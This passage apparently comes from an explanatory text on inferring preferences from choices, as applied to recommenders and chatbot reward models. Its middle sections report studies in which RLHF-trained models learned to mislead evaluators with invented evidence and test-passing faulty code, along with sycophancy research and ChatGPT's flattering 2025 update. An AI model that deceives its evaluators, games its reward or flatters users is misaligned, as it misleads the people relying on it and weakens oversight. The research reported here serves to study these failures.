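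The firm can seldom tell these situations apart, because it sees only what people save. Those who save little may be making the largest errors, or they may have the best reasons for saving little, such as high-interest debt. Even the much simpler question of what share of employees preferred to be in the plan can be hard to answer, and Goldin and Reck could give only a wide range. Beshears and colleagues agree with Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman that governments are unlikely to work out what people want and choose well on their behalf. Letting people opt out reduces the harm to those who know that a policy doesn't suit them and get around to leaving, but it does less for those who don't notice.

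### Protecting opportunity

These difficulties led Sugden to look for a standard that doesn't depend on knowing what people prefer. Bernheim and Rangel cite his 2004 work as an example of abandoning choice as the basis for judging policies. Under his *opportunity criterion*, it is good for people to have more options, whatever they turn out to want. Joe should be able to buy cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, and nobody has to decide which he truly prefers. A policy that took cake off the menu would count as a loss for him even if he had chosen fruit every day for a month.

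A planner needs much less information to apply the criterion, because it depends on what people can choose and not on how they rank their options or how often they make mistakes. It also does not treat inconsistency as a defect. However, it registers no loss when a worker puts all her savings into her employer's stock because she thinks the stock is safe, since she can still diversify even the day before the firm collapses. Anyone who cares about how her life goes, as well as what she was free to do, will want to know whether she understood the risk.

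The criterion also doesn't settle every question about frames. A time limit that a woman can't override gives her an extra option in the morning, when she decides whether to set it, and takes options away in the evening. The analyst again has to decide whether to count her options in the morning or the evening. The cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. Joe can buy cake or fruit whichever is in front, so counting his options gives the manager no reason to prefer either arrangement.

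## Where the warning signs appear in data that AI systems learn from

A *preference learner* is any AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Video apps, online shops and social networks use such systems to learn from what people have watched, bought or clicked, and companies that train chatbots use them to learn from people's ratings. They all face the same problem as a cafeteria manager who puts last month's best seller at the front of the counter. If cake sold well only because it was at the front, it will stay there and go on selling well.

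In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that these systems often predict something other than what their designers hope to learn. A recommender, which selects what to show each user, predicts clicks, but its designers hope to learn preferences. If people often click on things they would rather not see, even a system that predicts every click perfectly will be wrong about what they want.

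### What the systems learn from

Four kinds of data matter most:

- Viewing and click logs record what a person opened, how long she stayed, and whether she liked it, shared it or replied. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would linger on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).
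- Purchase records show what she bought and what she paid.
- Users' ratings show how she reacted to a chatbot's answer, usually with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart.
- Paid comparisons come from raters who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, usually following the company's guidelines.

A recommender learns mostly from logs and purchases. It estimates how likely each user is to take each action the company counts, then ranks items by a weighted total. Suppose a video app estimates that Ana has a 60% chance of finishing a cooking video and a 5% chance of liking it. For a video of two celebrities quarrelling, the chances are 80% and 1%. If a like counts twice as much as finishing, the cooking video scores 0.60 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.70 and the quarrel scores 0.80 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.82, so Ana sees the quarrel first. If a like counts ten times as much, the scores are 1.10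 and 0.90, so she sees the cooking video first. Ana's viewing history can't show which weight is right, so the company has to choose one.

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. Engineers train the model on examples of good answers, then have it answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

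People can't score every answer, so companies train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the scores people would give. From paid comparisons, it typically learns to give each answer a number r, so that

P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters pick A three times out of four, A scores about 1.1 higher than B. The gap is the same whether a quarter of the raters preferred B or half had good reasons to pick A and the other half guessed.

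All five warning signs can appear in these data:

| Warning sign | Form it takes | What the log would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Autoplay; the top item in a list; no rating | Whether the person acted, what she saw, and what she would have chosen from a different list |
| Complexity | Long or technical answers | How long she had, whether she checked the answer, and whether it was correct |
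| Limited personal experience | Raters outside their field; new users | What she knew about the subject, and whether she ever learned how the answer turned out |
| Third-party marketing | Flattery or persuasion by the system itself | How she would have rated the same content without it |
| Choices over time | Clicks and ratings given on the spot | What she thought of the same item later |

Companies could easily record some of the missing data, such as whether a user pressed play. Other entries are missing because nobody asked the question, or because they concern something that never happened.

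### Clicks that involve little or no decision

When videos play automatically one after another, an hour of viewing may mean that a person chose six videos, or that she chose one and fell asleep. A log that counts only minutes is the same in both cases. Similarly, a purchase record doesn't show whether she decided to renew a subscription or forgot to cancel it.

The order of a list affects clicks because people are more likely to notice items near the top. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who notice either one click on it. If 90% of users notice the video at the top and 30% notice the one in tenth place, the click rates are 9% and 3%. A recommender that ignored position would treat the top video as three times as appealing.

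Doing nothing can also count as a negative rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot responses would get a heart from users. Only about 0.1% of responses got one. The researchers raised that share to 10% in their training data, so 900,000 of the million examples were responses without a heart.

Some users who didn't leave a heart may have disliked the response, but many probably never thought about reacting. Hearts were most common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and people often used them to say goodbye, so a correct answer to a tax question could easily look like a failure if judged by hearts.

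Even an active click may involve very little thought. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an algorithm learns different preferences from rushed choices than from unhurried ones. In the study, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. The researchers randomly attached names to real reviews to suggest each recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty.

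Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and those in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely. Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same other participants. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked films recommended by a participant's own group about 1 place higher than other films, while the one trained on rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

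A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The men's preference for their own group was less than 1 point in both conditions, too small to distinguish from zero, and no larger among those who were rushed. Yet both algorithms favoured the men's own group, by 1.9 places after training on unhurried choices and 3.3 after training on rushed ones.

Ranking can magnify small differences. Suppose people click on 18% of posts from their own group and 17% of posts from other groups, and the posts are otherwise alike. An algorithm that ranks by predicted clicks will put every post from a person's own group above every post from anyone else. With 50 posts of each kind, a difference of one percentage point in clicks becomes an average difference of 50 places in rank.

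Agan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Facebook. They recorded the first 60 posts in the News Feeds of 662 American users, who rated how much they wanted to see their friends' posts. Among posts that users equally wanted to see, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race higher. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions. In a separate survey, people said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But the two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

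To find out how much a recommendation changed a choice, an analyst would want to know what the person would have done without it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, give the example of someone who crosses town to a highly rated restaurant and ends up wishing she had gone to a café nearby. Her visit looks like a success in the restaurant's data, and the café has no record of her. Researchers studying retirement plans could compare employees under two defaults. The company making the recommendations can run a similar comparison by showing different lists to comparable users, but an outsider with only its log cannot.

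Chatbots have defaults too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and that a single default personality "can't capture every preference". Someone who keeps the default may like it or may not know she can change it.

### Answers that are hard to check

A person comparing two long answers about contract law may choose the one that sounds more convincing if she can't spot the errors in each. A language model trained on many such choices could learn to sound more convincing without becoming more accurate.

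Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training described above. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model based on users' general preferences between chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote computer programs.

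Evaluators then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had 3 minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had 10 minutes for each. The researchers knew the right answers from untimed human judgements and longer sets of program tests.

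| Task and training | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, and they accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the models were trained. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

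The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. But hurried judgements in the training data can't fully explain the result, because the people whose judgements of similar arguments were used in training had no time limit. The programming training used no human ratings. The researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators also relied on simple tests.

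These were small models from 2023, and the numbers may not apply to current systems. More recent evidence suggests that people still struggle to judge long answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' views on British policy in written conversations. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and elite debaters wrote 54. In one experiment, the researchers slowed an AI system down and limited its replies to about the debaters' length. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

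The limits also lowered participants' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants may have been right, since the shorter replies contained less information. But they were nearly as likely to accuse an accurate partner of making things up as an inaccurate one (correlation 0.05), and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. So a high rating for "I learned a lot" is poor evidence that what someone learned was true.

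### Raters who don't know the subject

A nurse who compares two answers about wound care can draw on years of seeing which wounds heal. If the next question is about pension tax, she has to judge by tone, layout and plausibility. Her two choices look the same in the data unless the company has recorded what she knows about each subject.

A rater who compares answers about pension tax may not get better with practice, because she seldom finds out what happened to anyone who followed the answer she picked. After a thousand comparisons she will be quicker and may have learned which choices her employer approves of, but she will know no more about pension tax unless someone checks her choices and explains her errors.

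Wen and colleagues didn't compare experts with beginners, so their results don't show how much expertise would help. Their experienced evaluators made many mistakes, which suggests that screening for general ability isn't enough when raters have little time.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide indirect evidence that knowledge matters. Their AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue, and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and the study measured how far opinions moved, not whether people recognised a good answer. Still, if less knowledgeable people respond more to the way an AI system argues, they will tend to rate that way of arguing more highly.

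Users learn from experience more easily than paid raters do. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a tap soon finds out whether the advice worked. But by then she has usually rated the answer, if she rated it at all, and has little reason to change her rating.

### Systems that influence their own ratings

When a user rates a chatbot's answer, the answer itself may persuade her to rate it highly. Researchers call one form of this *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users too much. An advertisement, by contrast, usually comes before a purchase, and an analyst can compare people who saw it with people who didn't.

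Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common sycophancy was in 11 language models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of the posts.

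The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering response or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got flattering responses rated them about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

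People who received flattering responses about a conflict were more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their willingness fell by 28% in imagined conflicts and 10% in real ones. This may be partly because the flattering responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

A company that trained a model on these ratings would be rewarding flattery. The experiments don't prove that flattery was bad for everyone who received it. Nobody established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A person may also enjoy reassurance, as the cola drinker enjoys her brand. However, someone who asks for advice usually wants to know whether she is right. If she gave a high rating because she thought the flattery was an honest assessment, she would no longer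 have that reason once she learned that the chatbot would have sided with her whatever she had done.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company had added a new source of scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main source, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

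OpenAI had combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The work at Meta isolates the effect of rewarding users' reactions more clearly. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. In a test with real users, the version with the most weight got 28% more hearts than the version with none. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model learned to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

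Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate at which users gave hearts, but this shows only that it could predict hearts. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and the researchers warn that the reward model mainly measures positive tone. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused to help them.

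Persuasion can change donations as well as ratings. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more. If we used the donations to estimate how much people cared about the charity, the estimate would depend heavily on whom they had just talked to.

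The researchers instructed the AI system to persuade people to donate, which an ordinary chatbot's developers would not normally do. The experiment therefore shows how much such a system can influence people, but not how much of this influence is present in existing training data. It also does not show that the donations were mistakes, since some people may have been glad to learn what their money could do.

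### Reactions on the spot and judgements later

Most logs record what people do within seconds or minutes of seeing something. To test whether this behavior matches what people want on reflection, Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's software had picked for each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked them whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

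Overall, people liked the software's selection slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers varied). But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were considerably angrier. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the software picked the tweets, so for politics, time spent didn't match what people said they wanted.

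Neither difference is large, and participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They answered right after reading each tweet, so the survey didn't measure later satisfaction. The study compares two immediate responses, one more considered than the other.

Relying on what people say they want can also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues worked out which tweets each person would have seen if her stated preferences had determined the ranking. Those tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because fewer came from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became less common, while attacks on her opponents stayed about as common. Someone could sincerely want this feed and still be worse informed because of it.

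Companies sometimes use return visits as a measure of longer-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. For a user with a 50% chance of returning, that would mean about 52%. People who are enthusiastic from the start may both give hearts and come back, so the hearts may not reflect any benefit from the chatbot. Returning is also a choice that needs checking, because people may come back out of habit.

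Asking people to judge the same thing again later gives better evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A log that ended with the conversation would have recorded opinions that mostly didn't last. The fading doesn't show that the first opinions were mistaken, since people forget good arguments too. But anyone who treated the first answers as participants' settled views would have been wrong about many of them.

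Later judgements are expensive to collect and hard to connect with a particular choice. A woman who feels after a year that she has wasted her evenings on a video app may have watched two thousand videos. The company can learn something about its app from her regret, but not which videos it shouldn't have shown her.

### Where the comparison with consumers breaks down

The warning signs come from research on people who choose for themselves and live with the results, but paid raters usually do neither. A man who compares two answers about breastfeeding may never need the advice, and his employer may have told him to prefer short answers regardless of his own opinion. His choice partly reflects the guidelines and his guess at what a mother would find useful. Han and colleagues argue for learning from users partly because raters who follow guidelines may not share users' priorities. But users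 can misjudge what is good for them, and some guidelines exist to prevent that. Requiring raters to mark down flattery, for example, might serve users better than relying on the heart reactions users give.

Users sometimes interact with content, or avoid it, to influence what others will see. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* by Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), 32 of 100 people said they had done this. Some people click "like" on posts by authors they think the software is suppressing, whether or not they want to read them. A worker choosing a pension fund has no comparable reason to think about what someone else's software will learn from the choice.

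Many ratings are also judgements of fact. If a rater says that a program works and it crashes, she is wrong whatever she prefers. This makes mistakes easier to identify than in retirement savings, where the analyst can count flagged choices but seldom knows which ones were mistakes. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could measure how often evaluators were wrong, and how training changed that, without knowing anything about their tastes.

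A single rating often mixes fact and taste. A rater may pick an answer because it is accurate, because it is polite, or because it is accurate enough and much easier to read. An answer key can show that she chose the less accurate one, but not whether she missed the error or thought clarity mattered more. To find out, an analyst would have to ask her separately about accuracy and about what she liked.

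Clicks and ratings also lack prices. Someone who buys branded aspirin pays extra for it, but clicking a heart on an answer is free, so it can't show how much a person values the answer or what she would give up to get it. Watching a video takes time, but she may not notice how much.

Preference learners also use one person's choices to infer what another wants, so they can be wrong about someone who has made no mistake. If most people who watch cooking videos also watch celebrity quarrels, a recommender may show quarrels to Ana before she has clicked on one. Uğurel and Yabe note that people who behave alike can differ in what makes them better off. Recommendations can be particularly poor for people with unusual tastes. Fedorova and colleagues trained a recommender on records from Goodreads, a site where people list the books they read, and found that it mostly suggested popular books to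 readers who would have preferred obscure ones.

The most important difference is that a preference learner changes the choices it later learns from. Suppose a recommender puts one of two equally appealing videos at the top by chance. That video gets three times as many clicks as the other, so the recommender keeps it there, and next month's clicks seem to confirm that people prefer it. An employer's default can perpetuate itself too, but a recommender may update its rankings every day for millions of people at once.

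Ranking software can affect more than the list it ranks. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the software shows them, and that writers may learn to produce whatever it promotes. Over time, even the plain list of recent tweets they used for comparison would partly reflect the software's earlier choices. An analyst studying a retirement plan can sometimes check what employees chose before the default changed, but a platform that has ranked everything from the start may have no earlier period to examine.

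## How a preference learner can use the warning signs

A company that has recorded whether each video played automatically must still decide how its preference learner should use that information. The usual method can't use it because it treats every choice as the same kind of evidence.

### The standard model of choice

Most preference learners assume that people tend to choose the better of two options, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. For options A and B, the usual formula is the one that reward models use for raters' comparisons:

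P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person chooses A, u_A and u_B are the values of the two options to her, and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the values. If A and B are equally good, she chooses A half the time. If A is worth 1 more, she chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3 more, 95% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Researchers also describe people who fit it as "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily rational".

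The formula is easier to use when we turn it around:

u_A − u_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing A, where ln is the natural logarithm. Positive log-odds favour A and negative ones favour B.

The model allows only for random mistakes that become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. If something makes people more likely to choose option A regardless of its value, the learner treats that influence as part of A's value.

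### Adding a term for autoplay

We can give the push its own term:

log-odds of choosing A = (u_A − u_B) + b × z

where z is 1 if A played automatically and 0 if the person had to select a video, and b is the amount that autoplay adds to the log-odds.

Suppose an app has two videos, a celebrity quarrel (A) and a cooking lesson (B). Sometimes the quarrel starts automatically, and users can keep watching or tap once to switch to the cooking lesson. At other times, the same users see the two videos side by side and must choose one.

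| | Watched A | Watched B | Share for A | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | 800 | 200 | 80% | +1.39 |
| Active selection | 30 | 70 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Pooled | 830 | 270 | 75% | +1.12 |

A learner that pools the data estimates that people prefer the quarrel, with log-odds of +1.12. But this number depends on how often the app uses autoplay. If the log had contained 100 autoplay events and 1,000 active selections, with the same shares within each type, the pooled log-odds would have been −0.64, and the learner would have estimated that people prefer the cooking lesson.

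A learner that trusts the active selections sets u_A − u_B to −0.85. The autoplay effect is then

b = 1.386 − (−0.847) = 2.23

which means that autoplay multiplies the odds of watching the quarrel by about nine. The sample of active selections is small, so the true share choosing A could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 40%. Even at 40%, most users would prefer the cooking lesson.

### Why accurate predictions cannot settle the matter

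Now suppose the app always uses autoplay, so the learner sees only the 1,000 events in the top row. It knows that u_A − u_B and b add up to 1.39, but many pairs of numbers do:

| Explanation | u_A − u_B | b | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users like the quarrel, and autoplay has no effect | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| Users like both equally, and autoplay does all the work | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
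| Users prefer the cooking lesson, but autoplay outweighs this | −0.85 | 2.23 | 80% |
| Users love the quarrel, but autoplay annoys them | 2.39 | −1.00 | 80% |

All four explanations fit the data and will predict the next thousand autoplay events equally well. With a million more events, we could estimate the sum more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how to divide it.

Data from active selections help only partly, because people who see two videos side by side may pick the one they think they *ought* to watch. If they do, active selection needs its own term, and we have three unknowns but only two equations. The data show that the two conditions differ by 2.23, but not which condition, if either, reveals what the videos are worth to users.

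Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even if we could predict everything she would ever do, any reward function could be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour.

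Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether that would help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Consider three absurd explanations of a woman's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to act as she does.
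- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- At every moment she wants to avoid what she does, and she always fails.

We can write each of these absurd explanations by describing her behaviour and adding a line or two. No complete explanation can be much shorter, because it has to reproduce the same behaviour, so the absurd ones are among the simplest.

A learner also can't use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite. If a woman usually picks cooking videos, she could like them and usually pick what she likes, or hate them and usually pick what she hates. Both explanations fit the data and are about equally long, but a recommender that adopted the wrong one would fill her feed with the videos she likes least.

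These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that made any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are *more* complex than absurd ones, because they have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

Economists face the same difficulty when two theories of welfare predict the same choices, as Norman's and Norma's did. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't derive from behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so people must share some such assumptions. Very weak assumptions would rule out the three absurd explanations. The explanations in the autoplay table are harder to choose between because all four are plausible.

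### What the warning signs add

Because passive choice is a warning sign, a preference learner has reason to record whether each video played automatically. It also has reason to treat active selection as the condition without a push, since a person who had to pick a video at least made a decision. Under that assumption, the learner can use the data to estimate how strongly autoplay pushes people to watch.

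The assumption may be wrong. Suppose the cooking lesson has a misleading thumbnail that adds 1.5 to the log-odds of selecting the lesson. Without the thumbnail, the log-odds for the quarrel would be −0.85 + 1.5 = +0.65, so users would prefer the quarrel after all. The effect of autoplay would be 0.73, about a third of the earlier estimate. Autoplay may also be part of what people value, since someone washing the dishes may be glad not to have to touch her phone.

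Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead a learner to infer a very wrong reward. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, but for whom the error in the inferred reward is over 70% of the maximum possible. However, this person's quirks have to affect precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

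Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which depends on a condition about how people respond to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better must never lead her to switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred reward then can't exceed a fixed multiple of the average error in the model of her behaviour, so halving the model's error halves this limit. Many common biases meet the condition, but they give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

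They tested this with simulated players who were shortsighted or overestimated their control, and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The human players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed expert play would misjudge where the players were trying to land. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones.

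The game had only one unknown, the position of the pad, and the researchers knew the right answer. With people's tastes, they would have nothing to check the estimate against. Hong and colleagues also assume that a learner with the right model of behaviour could identify a single reward function from the data, so their result doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that a learner can't find the right model from behaviour alone.

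A guarantee about small errors also doesn't help much when the error is large. If users really prefer the cooking lesson by 0.85, the standard model predicts that 30% of them will watch the quarrel under autoplay, but 80% do.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed a learner's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she can see both will conclude that the larger reward isn't worth much more to her. When the learner knew what kind of bias a person had, the bias sometimes made that person's preferences easier to infer.

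### Excluding flagged choices or giving them less weight

The simplest way to use a warning sign is to discard the choices it flags. In the autoplay example, this gives an estimate of −0.85 but discards 1,000 of the 1,100 observations. It also works less well if people who actively select videos have different tastes from those who rely on autoplay. For example, if most autoplay users like celebrity quarrels, a learner trained only on active selections would recommend cooking lessons to people who don't want them.

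To check for this, the company could turn off autoplay for a random sample of people who normally use it. If the learner can't predict what they select, its training data left out people like them.

Giving flagged choices less weight keeps more of the data, but someone has to choose the weight. If each autoplay event counts for a tenth of an active selection, the totals are 30 + 80 = 110 for the quarrel and 70 + 20 = 90 for the cooking lesson. If it counts for a twentieth, they are 70 and 80, and the cooking lesson ranks higher. The order changes at a weight of one fifteenth, and no one can tell from the log whether the right weight is above or below that.

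Giving choices less weight makes sense when they are merely noisy. When a condition shifts everyone's choices in the same direction, a lower weight reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several weights and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the ranking depends on the analyst's judgement as well as on users' choices.

### Randomizing the condition

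An app could instead decide at random who gets autoplay, so that the two groups are otherwise alike. The difference of 2.23 would then be a sound estimate of how autoplay changes behaviour. It would still not show that active selections reveal what users want, because the misleading thumbnail would affect everyone who had to select a video.

Randomizing which video comes next can expose this kind of error. Suppose autoplay raises the log-odds of whichever video comes next by the same amount. When the cooking lesson comes next, the log-odds for the quarrel should be −0.85 − 2.23 = −3.08, so about 4% of users should watch it. If 20% watch it instead, the log-odds are −1.39, the reverse of the result when the quarrel came next. The two autoplay results would then suggest that users like the videos equally, while active selections favour the cooking lesson. Either autoplay doesn't help both videos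 equally, or active selection has a bias of its own.

A company may worry that experiments will drive users away. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a theoretical and numerical study, suggests that when an app shows a list, the recommender can place less certain items beside popular ones and learn about them with little loss of engagement in the short term. This helps less with autoplay, which offers one video at a time. The study also finds that recommenders that maximise engagement can leave users much worse off than they could be.

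### Asking users later

The app could also ask people the next day which video they were glad to have watched. Their answers don't depend on what happened to play next, but people may give answers that sound respectable, and those who reply may be unusual. To test whether they are unusual, the company could offer a random group of users a payment for replying. If many more people in this group reply and their answers differ from the original ones, the original replies didn't represent all users.

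Companies get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they can't easily train a recommender on surveys alone. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) propose using the answers to decide how far to trust the clicks, based on a model of users with inconsistent preferences.

### Modelling impulse and judgement separately

Kleinberg and colleagues compare an app to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a considered side, "system 2". If a video appeals to a user's impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, her considered side decides whether to stay.

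Four numbers describe her session:

- q is the chance, after each video, that her considered side still wants another.
- p is the chance that impulse carries her on to the next video.
- v is the average value of a video to her while she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do with the time.

If she opens the app at all, the averages are

Videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

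Net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the videos she wants, and the part with p covers those she watches after she would have liked to stop. She gets nothing from the unwanted videos and loses W each time.

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, and the company tries two changes to its app:

| Version | q | p | Videos she wants | Unwanted videos | Net benefit |
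|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both changes double the average session from 5 videos to 10. One doubles her benefit and the other halves it, but a company that measured only session length would think them equally good. If the company made the app even harder to stop using, her benefit would reach zero at 10 unwanted videos per session. Beyond that point her considered side would refuse to open the app, so the company would see sessions lengthen until she suddenly quit.

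Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions. If p is greater than q, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer. But in the version that is harder to stop, the formulas imply that satisfaction rises with length up to about 25 videos, because people who stay longer tend to have been more interested. The average session is only 10 videos, so a survey could easily miss the problem. The company would learn more by giving the original and changed versions to random groups and comparing their satisfaction.

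It could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In this example they would say 5 videos, and the other 5 would show how strongly impulse affects them. Reducing unwanted viewing to zero isn't a sensible goal, since a person who never opens the app has none. Some content appeals both to impulse and to what a person wants on reflection, and improving it may also make it slightly harder to put down.

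The model treats the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones. Bernheim disputes this when he asks whether plans deserve more trust than choices made in the moment. The same session lengths could also come from a user who plans to watch 5 videos because she feels guilty about relaxing, but is happier when she watches 10. To tell these cases apart, the company could ask people about their plans beforehand and their satisfaction afterwards. If people who watch more than they planned are usually glad they did, the model wrongly counts the extra videos as a loss.

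### Can users correct the learner themselves?

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a similar model to study what users would have to do to get better recommendations. In this version, the user's considered side decides whether to start listening or watching, and the impulsive side determines how long the user continues.

One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer who distracts her. Suppose she listens to 10 songs when she starts with the singer and 4 when she starts with calm music. A recommender that maximises listening will keep offering her the singer unless she refuses more than 60% of the time, because at that rate the singer averages 4 songs per offer, the same as calm music. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

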